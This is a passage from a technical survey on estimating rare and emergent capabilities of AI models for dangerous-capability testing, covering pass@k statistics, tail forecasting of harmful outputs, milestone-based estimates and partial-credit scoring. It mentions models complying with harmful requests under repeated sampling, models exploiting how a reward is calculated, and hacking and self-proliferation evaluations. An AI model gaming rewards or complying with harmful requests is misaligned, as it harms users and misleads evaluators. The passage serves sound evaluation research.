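Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on programming puzzles based on the game Manufactoria. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in its training data. On one family of puzzles, the model failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle, and training with a pass-fail reward did not change this. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, and later switched back to the pass-fail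 reward. For about 450 training steps after the switch, fewer than 1 percent of programs passed every test. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole family.

Partial credit rose before this jump, but the first stage of training rewarded it. When the researchers rewarded partial credit alone, it levelled off after about 100 steps, so it could not have indicated when the jump would come. Partial credit also rose modestly on a harder family of puzzles, but no program ever passed every test there, so a rise in partial credit did not reliably predict full success.

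Rare full successes may have been a better signal. At a success rate of 0.5 percent, a training step with the default 768 attempts would produce about four successes, but an evaluation with ten attempts would usually produce none.

Success on easier versions of a task can also be informative, but it is difficult to choose the right version. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to find a path through a network with ten branches, each ten points long. The model never succeeded, and three methods designed to help with rare rewards also failed. Two of these methods score each step by whether attempts that continue from it succeed, so every step scores zero if no attempt succeeds. When they added networks with five branches of length five to the training data, the model learned the hard task. A model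 trained only on these easier networks already solved about 65 percent of the hard ones. But adding networks with only two branches, or with branches of length two, did not help.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. If training problems get harder in small steps, progress at one level makes success at the next more likely, and learning is smooth. Large gaps between levels cause long plateaus.

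Developers also use partial credit to train agents. *T1* (2026) rewarded an agent for each check it passed because complete successes were too rare to learn from. A developer can therefore use partial credit on a dangerous task to train the missing ability, as well as to measure progress toward it.

A model that occasionally solves a problem may still fail to learn it through training. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) examined problems that three small models initially solved less than 10 percent of the time. Between 17 and 30 percent of these problems remained below that level after training, even though the models had produced correct solutions to them during training. Those solutions were about as likely as the correct solutions to problems that the models later learned. However, training on the problems that stayed hard would change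 the model's parameters in directions that had less in common with those for the rest of the training data.

A short trial run of training may be the most practical predictor. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, found that mathematics problems with similar initial success rates responded very differently to training. A short run on a sample of the problems predicted how the full set would rank by late success, with a correlation of 0.876. Like the fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues, this approach trains a model a little to estimate what it could learn.

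*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a jump in a model's average reward for writing machine-checkable programs, from 0.022 to 0.539 on problems held out from training. It cautions that a higher reward does not by itself establish better verification ability, because a model may exploit the way the reward is calculated.

Changes in elicitation can have a similar effect without altering the model's parameters. A new prompt, better tools or more time to reason may bring out an ability that earlier tests missed. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's cyber range Cooling Tower, but readers could not tell from the scores alone whether training or elicitation was responsible.

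### Telling an artifact from a real jump

Zhao recommends checking continuous scores, subsets of the data, prompts and internal measures before accepting that an ability is emergent. This recommendation and the experiments above suggest a test with four checks. The test requires results from before and after the jump, so testers can use it to explain a jump but not to predict one.

| Check | Result that suggests an artifact | Result that suggests a real jump |
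|---|---|---|
| Rescore the same outputs with a continuous metric chosen in advance | The score improves steadily, and beyond chance, during the flat stretch | The score stays at chance and jumps at the same point |
| Add questions, attempts and intermediate checkpoints | A low but rising success rate fills the gap | The gap remains |
| Repeat the training with other seeds and plot each run separately | All runs follow a similar gradual curve | Runs form two clusters or jump at different times |
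| Give the earlier model the later model's prompts and tools | The earlier model succeeds too, so the jump came from elicitation | The earlier model still fails |

The first check takes the least effort, but passing it does not rule out hidden progress. In sparse parity, the network may already have found some of the right positions while every score based on its answers is still at chance. If testers suspect a particular mechanism, they can add a fifth check by transferring that mechanism from the later model to the earlier one.

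The jump in GPT-3's multiplication looks largely like an artifact on the first two checks, which Schaeffer and colleagues ran in 2023. Pythia's jump on the repetition task looks real, because the probability of the correct token rose abruptly, the timing differed between seeds, and transferring the attention patterns produced the ability in a checkpoint that had not yet acquired it.

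## Repeated sampling, pass@k and rare successes

A model that fails every attempt in a short test may still succeed once in a hundred attempts, and the most direct way to find out is to run the task many more times. Testers usually summarise such runs as pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

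$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

### Estimating pass@k

A tester does not know $p$, only that $c$ of $n$ recorded runs succeeded. The obvious approach is to use the observed rate $c/n$ in the formula. Two successes in 200 runs give a rate of 1 percent, so the estimated chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 0.39.

This approach gives estimates that are too low on average. The formula flattens as $p$ rises, so a lucky test raises the estimate by less than an equally unlucky one lowers it. If the true rate were 1 percent, the estimates from many such 200-run tests would average about 0.36, below the correct value of 0.39.

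The standard estimator avoids $p$ altogether. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes it as the chance that a randomly chosen group of $k$ runs contains a success. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such groups, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures, so

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If $c=2$ of $n=200$ runs succeed and $k=50$, the first success falls outside the chosen 50 with probability 150/200, and the second is then also left out with probability 149/199. The chance that both are left out is the product, 0.56, so the pass@50 estimate is 0.44. The estimator is unbiased because any $k$ of the recorded runs had the same chance of containing a success as $k$ new runs would have.

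Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, credit the formula to the 2021 paper that introduced the programming test HumanEval. The formula works only when $n$ is at least $k$, and its estimates can be very imprecise. One success in the 200 runs would have given an estimate of 0.25, and three would have given 0.58. When $n$ equals $k$, the estimate can only be zero or one.

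### Succeeding once, on average or every time

Two models with the same average success rate can have very different pass@k. For example, model A might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest, while model B solves every task half of the time.

| | Average success | At least one of ten attempts succeeds | All ten attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

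Pass@k is the relevant measure when an attacker can retry and check each result. Someone writing code to exploit a software flaw can test each version on a private copy of the software, and needs only one version to work. Model B would be far more useful to this attacker.

If one failure ends the attack, for example by setting off an alarm, the attacker depends on the success rate of a single attempt, $p$. Extra attempts in private don't help unless they reveal which version will work. If a plan requires the same step to succeed ten times in a row, the relevant figure is $p^{10}$, the chance that all ten attempts succeed.

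Checking also has to be reliable. Suppose that 0.1 percent of attempts succeed, and that the attacker's check accepts every success but also 1 percent of failures. Then about ten of every eleven attempts that pass the check are failures.

### What zero successes rule out

When every run fails, the estimate of pass@k is zero whether the tester made ten runs or ten thousand. An upper bound on the success rate is more informative. The 95 percent bound is the rate at which $n$ failures in a row would still happen 5 percent of the time:

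$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

The bound is 26 percent for ten independent runs, about 3 percent for 100, and close to $3/n$ for large $n$.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, warn that common approximations can produce zero-width intervals on small samples, which would wrongly suggest that the model cannot succeed. They recommend a Bayesian estimate that treats every success rate as equally likely before the test. After 100 failures, this gives an average estimate of about 1 percent.

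Even 100 runs without a success provide little reassurance about a persistent attacker. The true success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, the 95 percent upper confidence bound, and at that rate an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that an attacker with $k$ attempts has at most a 5 percent chance of success, a tester needs about $58 \times k$ runs without a success, or more than 5,800 runs for 100 attempts.

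One failed run on each of 100 different tasks gives the same 3 percent upper bound, but only on the average success rate across those tasks. The upper bound for any single task is 95 percent. Neither bound applies to better prompts or tools the tester did not try.

### Sampling until a success

A fixed number of attempts wastes effort on easy questions and may be too small for hard ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let the number vary. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until $r$ of them are correct and estimates the success rate as

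$$\widehat{p}=\frac{r}{K}$$

where $K$ is the total number of attempts. In theory this can measure any success rate above zero. In practice, the researchers stopped after 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, depending on the test.

The formula gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the success rate that makes the observed number of attempts most probable. This estimate is too high on average when $r$ is small, and the researchers suggest values of $r$ as low as one or two. If the true rate is 1 percent, the estimate averages 4.7 percent for $r=1$ and 1.9 percent for $r=2$, because an early lucky success produces a very high estimate. When $r$ is at least two, using $(r-1)/(K-1)$ instead removes this bias.

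Hu, Liu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data, one mostly code and the other a mixture of code and text. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of one with 2.4 billion. If the loss on each token of the answer falls towards zero at the same power-law rate, the success rate at model size $N$ is

$$P(N)=e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. The researchers fitted this curve either to the average over a test or to each question separately. For questions with too few successes, they also used the loss on the reference answer. The table gives the errors relative to the actual success rate.

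| Test | Actual success rate | Error with one curve per test | Error with one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | 9.3% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 21% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.35% | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.26% | 8.7% | 19% |

The error of 0.05 percent is probably partly luck, since the same method missed by 2.9 percent on the same test in the other series. The forecasts also reached only about 2.5 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Still, PassUntil measured success rates on Emoji Movie that an ordinary test would usually record as zero. That task, in which models name films from emojis, was a standard example of an emergent ability.

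Some tasks remained unpredictable even with finer resolution. On five of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, such as rewriting dates in an invented format, success rates grew faster than the formula predicts, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts.

PassUntil also fails where guessing can succeed. On a question with four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, so sampling stops after a few attempts and small differences in ability can't be distinguished from chance. Some Emoji Movie questions had the same problem because the film's title was a common word, such as "it". Large and small models produced these titles about equally often, and the researchers removed the questions.

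### Why a benchmark can follow a power law

The chance that all $k$ attempts at a single problem fail falls exponentially with $k$. At a success rate of 10 percent, each further attempt reduces that chance by a tenth. But the unsolved share of a whole benchmark often falls much more slowly, in proportion to $k^{-b}$ for some positive constant $b$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traced this difference to the hardest problems.

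After $k$ attempts, a model has probably solved the problems whose success rates are well above $1/k$ and probably not those well below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of problems with success rates below $1/k$. If the share of problems with success rates below a small value $x$ is proportional to $x^b$, the unsolved share is proportional to $k^{-b}$.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation. If the density of success rates near zero is $Cp^{b-1}$, and $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$, then for large $k$

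$$1-\text{pass@}k\approx\int_0^\infty Cp^{b-1}e^{-kp}\,dp=C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and the gamma function $\Gamma(b)$ is fixed for any given $b$. At $b=0.3$, making ten times as many attempts halves the unsolved share.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this account on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that models normally refuse. The failure rate on each one fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average failure rate followed a power law for most models. Llama 3 8B was the exception. It complied with every harmful request within the sampling budget, and with no extremely hard requests to slow the decline, its average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

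The usual way to extrapolate pass@k from a few attempts to many is to assume a power law and fit a straight line to the estimates on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues found that such lines often predicted success rates above 100 percent. The estimates all come from the same runs, so their errors are not independent, and the power law may hold only at larger values of $k$.

They instead fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one, to the success counts on each problem. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had used the same family to explain the power law. They also gave each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. With 10,000 attempts spread over 100 to 200 problems, their forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 attempts per problem. The forecasts still depend on the assumed shape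 of the distribution at success rates too low for the test to measure.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from the tail

A deployed model may answer billions of queries, so a harmful response that never appears in testing can still appear in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among as many as 90,000 queries. For each query, they measured the probability of a harmful output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. In most experiments, they computed this probability from the token probabilities of one specific response.

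They then kept only the ten highest probabilities. Let $q(n)$ be the probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that its negative logarithm follows a power law for large $n$:

$$-\log q(n)=A\,n^{-\beta}$$

The constants $A$ and $\beta$ come from a straight line fitted to the ten queries on suitable logarithmic axes. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in queries halves the negative logarithm.

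| Number of queries | $-\log q(n)$ | Harmful-output probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | 29% |

Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict misuse across 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of settings, including tests with only 100 queries, 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst query were that close, and 34 percent were too low. In a smaller experiment that sampled full responses, the method's predictions of when the worst query's probability would exceed one half were correct 75 percent of the time.

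Later tests gave mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from a test that used a random 30 percent of 7,725 harmful queries for fitting and the other 70 percent for checking. This was an easy test because the queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both sets.

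Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested Jones and colleagues' forecasting method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's response began with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts.

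They identify two main reasons for such underestimates. The highest risks may rise faster than the fitted line, or the test set may lack a rare kind of query that appears in deployment. If one prompt in a hundred million causes a failure, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred. A curve fitted to the common prompts can't reliably predict how the model will respond to the rare ones.

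In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI took a more direct approach, replaying past conversations with a new model and measuring how often it gave undesired responses. It then compared these rates with those after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were about ten times that. The method cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so it does not replace forecasts from the tail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities.

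These forecasts all concern models that already exist, either one model in wider use or a new model. They don't predict when a later generation of models will acquire an ability.

### Guesses, correlated attempts and cost

At large $k$, a model can score well on pass@k by guessing. On a four-option question, ten random guesses include the right answer 94 percent of the time. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses include it 63 percent of the time. A tester can compare the model's score with the score expected from guessing, but a model may also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which is harder to detect. Tasks that require a working program are much harder to pass by luck.

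The formulas also assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Suppose a model succeeds 2 percent of the time with half of the possible prompts and never with the others. Its average success rate is 1 percent, which would imply a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If the tester picks one prompt at random and uses it for all 100, the chance is only 43 percent. Real attackers can learn from each failure and change their approach, so they may succeed sooner than the formula predicts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attempts that depend on earlier ones.

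Cost limits what repeated sampling can detect. At a success rate of one in 100,000, a tester needs 100,000 attempts on average to see one success. That many attempts may be affordable for short answers but not for an agent that works for hours on each one, which is one reason to report success as a function of total spending.

Hariri and colleagues argue that pass@k also ranks models unreliably. They ran eleven models 80 times on each of four mathematics contests and used the ranking by average success over all 80 runs as the reference. On two contests, rankings by pass@k often failed to converge to the reference. On the other two, they took about 70 and 49 runs on average to converge, compared with 44 and 27 for rankings by average success. Because the reference was based on average success, some disagreements may reflect a real difference between succeeding often and succeeding at least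 once.

### Whether a base model's pass@k predicts trained ability

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but has not had further training, such as reinforcement learning. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, further training might make that solution common. Pass@k at large $k$ would then be an early warning of what the trained model could do.

Researchers disagree about how far this holds. On one view, reinforcement learning mostly increases the frequency of solutions the base model could already produce, so the base model's pass@k at large $k$ is roughly a ceiling for the trained model. Supporters point to cases where a base model overtakes its trained version when both get many attempts. This can happen if training narrows the range of answers a model tries. For example, a base model that solves each problem in 5 percent of attempts has a pass@100 of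 about 99 percent, while a trained model that always solves 80 percent of the problems and never solves the rest stays at 80 percent.

Opponents argue that training can also create abilities, and that a base model's rare successes may be lucky guesses. The programming puzzles of Sun and colleagues seem to support them, because the model failed 128 attempts at each puzzle and solved the whole family after training. But after 128 failures on one puzzle, the upper bound on the model's success rate for that puzzle is still 2.3 percent. The failures across the family lower the bound on the average success rate, but they cannot prove that the model had no chance. The training also gave credit for partly correct programs, so it could build on attempts that pass@k counted as failures.

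Rare success does not guarantee that training will work, since some problems stayed hard for Chen, He and Zhao's models. A tester who finds rare successes on a dangerous task therefore cannot infer from pass@k alone how much training would raise the success rate. But the tester has good reason to try a short trial training run like Zhou and colleagues'.

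## Estimating success on a long task from its milestones

Running an agent many times is rarely practical when each attempt takes hours. In 2024, Phuong and other researchers at Google DeepMind introduced two ways to estimate a very low success rate from far fewer runs. In the milestone method, testers measure the agent's success rate on each stage of the task separately and multiply the rates. In expert best-of-N, a human steers the agent to success, and the tester converts the amount of steering into a probability of success.

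### Multiplying the chances at each stage

The tester starts the agent from a prepared state, as if it had already passed the earlier milestones, and records how often it passes the next one. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, write the estimate for a task with $n$ milestones as

$$P(\text{task})=P(M_1)\times P(M_2\mid M_1)\times\cdots\times P(M_n\mid M_{n-1})$$

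where $P(M_2\mid M_1)$ is the chance of passing the second milestone after passing the first.

Suppose an agent has to find a flaw in a server, break in, gain administrator rights and copy a protected file. It passes these stages with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so its chance of completing the whole task is 0.8 percent. Ten full runs would show no success about 92 percent of the time, and on average fewer than one of the ten would reach the last stage. Starting ten runs at each stage, from a state where the earlier stages are already complete, gives ten observations of every stage. Multiplying the four observed success rates then gives an estimate for the whole task. This estimate is still zero if the agent fails all ten runs at any stage, but here that happens only about 42 percent of the time.

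With 100 runs per stage, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 100 full runs. If the stages are equally long, the two methods take about the same amount of work. Højmark and colleagues prove that if success requires every milestone, the product of the stage success rates never has a higher variance than the estimate from the same number of full runs.

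The separate rates also show where the agent gets stuck. Raising the last stage's rate from 0.1 to 0.4 would quadruple the chance of success to 3.2 percent, while perfecting the first stage would raise it only to 1 percent. Awarding points for each milestone would also measure progress, but would not give a probability of success.

The DeepMind team used a Bayesian version of the calculation, which gives an upper limit on the chance of success even when the agent never passes a milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes one result from the team's tests of self-proliferation, which covers tasks such as setting up an agent's own infrastructure or acquiring resources. On a task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. The team's upper limit on the chance of success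 in one complete run was below one in 2,700.

### What the multiplication assumes

The product equals the true success rate only under these conditions:

- The agent has to pass the milestones in a fixed order.
- No other route leads to success.
- The prepared states resemble the states that the agent reaches by itself.

When the main route is hard, an alternative route can raise the true success rate well above the estimate. In the server example, the model might succeed in another 3 percent of runs by finding an administrator's password in a backup and going straight to the protected file. The true success rate would then be 3.8 percent, nearly five times the estimate.

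Engineers use a similar product, in a technique called subset simulation, to estimate how often a structure or machine will fail. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies subset simulation to rare model behaviour, and Parulekar and Liu use a related method. Both methods define their stages by a numerical score, so an output that reaches the highest level has exceeded all the lower ones and can't skip a stage. Each stage also starts from samples that passed the previous one. Milestones that a person writes for a hacking or research task don't guarantee either of these properties.

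### Converting human help into a probability

The DeepMind team turned to expert best-of-N when an agent could not complete a task even with milestones. At each step, the agent proposes $N$ possible actions, and the tester ranks them by the probability the model gives them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the action at rank $i_j$ in step $j$, the estimate is

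$$P(\text{task})\approx\prod_j\frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}$$

For example, an expert who picks ranks 1, 1 and 3 in a three-step task gives an estimate of $\frac12\times\frac12\times\frac1{12}$, or about 2 percent. The idea comes from information theory. The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to one over an endless list, so they can serve as probabilities for the ranks. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more information they supply and the lower the estimate.

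The weights are seriously flawed because none is larger than one half. An agent that always completes a ten-step task gets an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024, even if the expert accepts its top-ranked action at every step. Adding a trivial step, such as printing a message at the end, halves the estimate but barely changes the agent's chance of success. Højmark and colleagues point out that an easy task with many trivial steps can get the same score as a hard one. No conversion table could then recover the true success rates from the scores.

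They also derive the correct weight for each action, which is the probability that the agent would take the action by itself divided by the probability that the expert-guided process takes it. This ratio is close to one when almost any proposed action would make progress.

The method works on tasks that don't divide into milestones, and it can bring out behaviour that the agent would rarely show alone. But it takes a lot of human effort, because a person has to read several proposals at every step.

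### How the estimates compared with real success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for the researchers to measure the true success rate. The agents used GPT-4o on six tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo on four. The tasks involved running commands and Python code or solving logic and mathematics problems, and each had between two and eight milestones. The researchers made 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs at each milestone, starting each later stage from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous one. For expert best-of-N, they made three runs per task with 16 proposed actions at each step.

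They graded the full runs in two ways. Outcome grading required only a correct final answer, while strict grading also required the agent to submit the correct result at every milestone, in order. The table gives the results for six of the tasks, in percent.

| Task | Success, outcome grading | Success, strict grading | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
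| Modify and run a script | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 48 | 38 | 31.7 | 39.8 | 1.7 |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 79 | 46 | 39.2 | 47.7 | 0.4 |
| Food sales calculation | 95 | 73 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 5.5 |
| Freon volume calculation | 91 | 58 | 55.6 | 64.9 | 0.2 |
| Repeated doubling | 96 | 96 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 0.4 |

Under outcome grading, the milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks. The method's upper limit, meant to exceed the true rate with 97.5 percent probability, was too low on seven. On two of those, it was too low by less than two percentage points, which chance could explain, since the measured success rates on these tasks have standard errors of about four points. On four others, it was too low by 8 to 31 points. On the script task, the limit was a tenth of the measured rate.

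Under strict grading, the upper limit was too low on only one task. The multiplication therefore worked when the milestones were the only accepted route, and most of the error came from runs that reached the right answer without passing every milestone. A third of all runs on the freon task did this, though some may have done the intermediate work without submitting it correctly, rather than taking a different route. The researchers had chosen tasks in which each stage depends on the one before. In open-ended work, such as fixing several faults in a large program, an agent can often proceed in many orders, and the milestone estimate would probably miss more of its successes.

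Expert best-of-N underestimated the true rate on all ten tasks, and its estimate was below the milestone estimate on every task except the script task. In the doubling task, the agent submits the number 1, then doubles it repeatedly until it has passed eight milestones. The agent succeeded 96 percent of the time, but expert best-of-N estimated 0.4 percent. The formula gives 0.4 percent for any eight-step task if the expert always accepts the top-ranked action. The estimates were too low even though the researchers left out runs in which the agent failed despite the expert's help, which raised the averages.

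This evidence includes little on tasks with low success rates, where the methods matter most. On nine of the ten tasks, the agent succeeded at least a quarter of the time, so a tester would not have needed either method. The exception was the script task, where the agent succeeded in three of 100 runs. Allowing for chance, its true success rate on that task could be as low as about 0.6 percent, which is still twice the milestone method's upper limit.

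Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it. An overestimate may lead a developer to run more tests or add safeguards that the model does not need. An underestimate may lead the developer to release a model that can do the dangerous task. Repeated attempts make the error larger. At the script task's measured success rate of 3 percent, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 46 percent of the time. The estimated rate of 0.1 percent would put that chance at about 2 percent.

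A constant bias would matter less to a tester who only wanted to see a trend across models. But more capable models will probably find more routes the test's designers did not foresee, so the underestimate could grow as models become more dangerous.

### Prepared states and naturally reached states

The script task was also the one where the milestone method failed under strict grading. Only seven of 100 runs had passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor, which made the next stage harder. Starting the second stage from these solutions gave an overall estimate of 0.1 percent, compared with a true rate of 1 percent. When the team started it from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3 percent.

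Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, measured the effect of starting states by letting one model continue another's work. They compared a weaker model, trained to imitate demonstrations, with a stronger one trained by reinforcement learning. On 180 travel-planning tasks, a first model gathered information, and a second took over just before the first model's final step. With 7 billion parameters, the weaker model succeeded on 20.0 percent of tasks when it continued from its own work and 38.9 percent when it continued from the stronger model's. With 1.5 billion parameters, the rates were 6.1 and 7.8 percent. A tester who prepared states from the stronger model's runs would have overestimated the weaker model's success rate at both sizes.

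A second experiment used household tasks in a text-based simulation. To control for how much work remained, Liu and Qian kept only states exactly two actions from success and gave the second model exactly two actions. The weaker model finished from 43.8 percent of the states it had reached itself and 58.6 percent of those the stronger model had reached. This gap is uncertain because the first figure is based on only 16 states and the two sets came from a different mix of tasks, but it had the same direction in a second set of rooms. The stronger model finished from at least 93 percent of the states in both groups.

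Such gaps may arise partly because agents repeat or build on their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested this by having models keep a running sum over many turns and replacing some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the later answers became. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this problem.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested a small model that numbered a long series of records. He changed one number in the model's history to ten more than the correct value. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a message before each new record gave the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps. A human-written starting state normally contains no such errors, so an agent that starts from one may do better than it would in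 a real run. The agent can also do worse, because it has to continue from unfamiliar code or notes that it did not write.

Clean starting states can make a milestone estimate too high and alternative routes can make it too low, so an estimate can be close to the true rate because the two errors cancel. Starting each stage from states the agent reached in its own earlier runs reduces the first error, but it requires runs that passed the previous stage. If an agent never passes the second milestone, a tester has to prepare the starting state for the third in some other way.

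Milestone rates may not carry over from one model to its successor either. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a security task that required finding a value in a simulated network and reusing it several steps later. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find the value, but once it found it, it completed the task about 98 percent of the time. A hint about which services used which protocol raised the share of runs that found the value to 95.4 percent, compared with 65.5 percent for an uninformative message of the same length.

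The same hint had the opposite effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Finding the value also no longer reliably predicted that the model would complete the task, because many of its failures came after that step. A tester who reused the older model's 98 percent rate for the later stages would have overestimated the newer model's chance of success after finding the value.

### How much a record of failures can rule out

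Even when every milestone run fails, the upper limit on the success rate is above zero, as it is with full runs, and an agent in real use may make many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts a record of only failures can cover, and found that the number depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

They count each try at a single milestone as one attempt. Suppose a task has $k$ milestones, with success probabilities $p_1$ to $p_k$, and consists of $a$ sections. A failure sends the agent back to the start of its current section, but it keeps the sections it has completed. Its chance of finishing the task within $B$ attempts is then at most

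$$\binom{B-k+a}{a}\times p_1p_2\cdots p_k$$

The first factor is the number of ways the required successes can fall among the $B$ attempts. If every failure erases all progress, the whole task is one section and the agent needs $k$ successes in a row, which can start at $B-k+1$ different points. If the agent keeps every milestone it passes, each milestone is its own section and the successes can fall anywhere. The factor is then the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $B$, which grows much faster with $B$.

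In the DeepMind tests, the agent failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Assuming its success probability was the same at every milestone, a probability of 8.8 percent would still produce 40 failures in 40 runs 2.5 percent of the time. The product of the four probabilities would then be about 0.006 percent, the highest value consistent with the results at 97.5 percent confidence.

If failure erases all progress, the formula puts the chance of completion below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts, because $166\times0.006$ percent is just under 1 percent. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports a chance below 1 percent for only 10 attempts. If the agent saves its progress once, halfway through, the formula supports the same bound for 20 attempts.

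An agent with an 8.8 percent chance of passing each milestone has less than a 1 percent chance of finishing within 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but more than a 99.9 percent chance if it keeps its progress.

More testing helps much less when the agent keeps its progress. For a task with four milestones, the table shows the number of attempts covered at the same 1 percent risk and 97.5 percent confidence.

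| Failed test runs at each milestone | Attempts covered if failure erases all progress | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Increasing the test runs from 10 to 40 covers more than 200 times as many attempts if the agent needs four successes in a row, but fewer than four times as many if it keeps its progress. More failed runs lower the highest plausible success rate at every milestone. These reductions compound for an agent that must pass all four milestones in a row, while an agent that keeps its progress can make up for each one with more tries at that milestone.

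Which case applies depends on the task. A hacker whom the defenders lock out may have to start again, while one who has stolen a working password keeps that progress. An agent that writes software can usually save its files. Unless a tester has good evidence that failure erases progress, the smaller number is safer to use.

Both numbers also depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. It requires that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use never exceeds its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The milestone runs do not test this assumption, and it could fail if the agent learns from its failures or if its successes share a hidden cause. Suppose an agent finds a trick in one campaign out of ten that gets it past every milestone, and otherwise passes none. Separate tests of two milestones would each give a 10 percent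 success rate. Multiplying these rates gives 1 percent, but the agent's real chance of passing both is 10 percent.

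## Partial-credit scores, their reliability and how they can be gamed

Partial credit is easier to collect than success rates for separate milestones, because testers run the whole task and award points for whatever the agent completed. But the score depends on how they award the points and who grades the work.

### Four ways to award points

The simplest way to give partial credit is to count completed steps. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tests agents on hacking exercises. It divides a published solution to each exercise into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining control of an ordinary user account. An automated evaluator reads the record of each run and marks each checkpoint as passed or failed. The score is the number passed.

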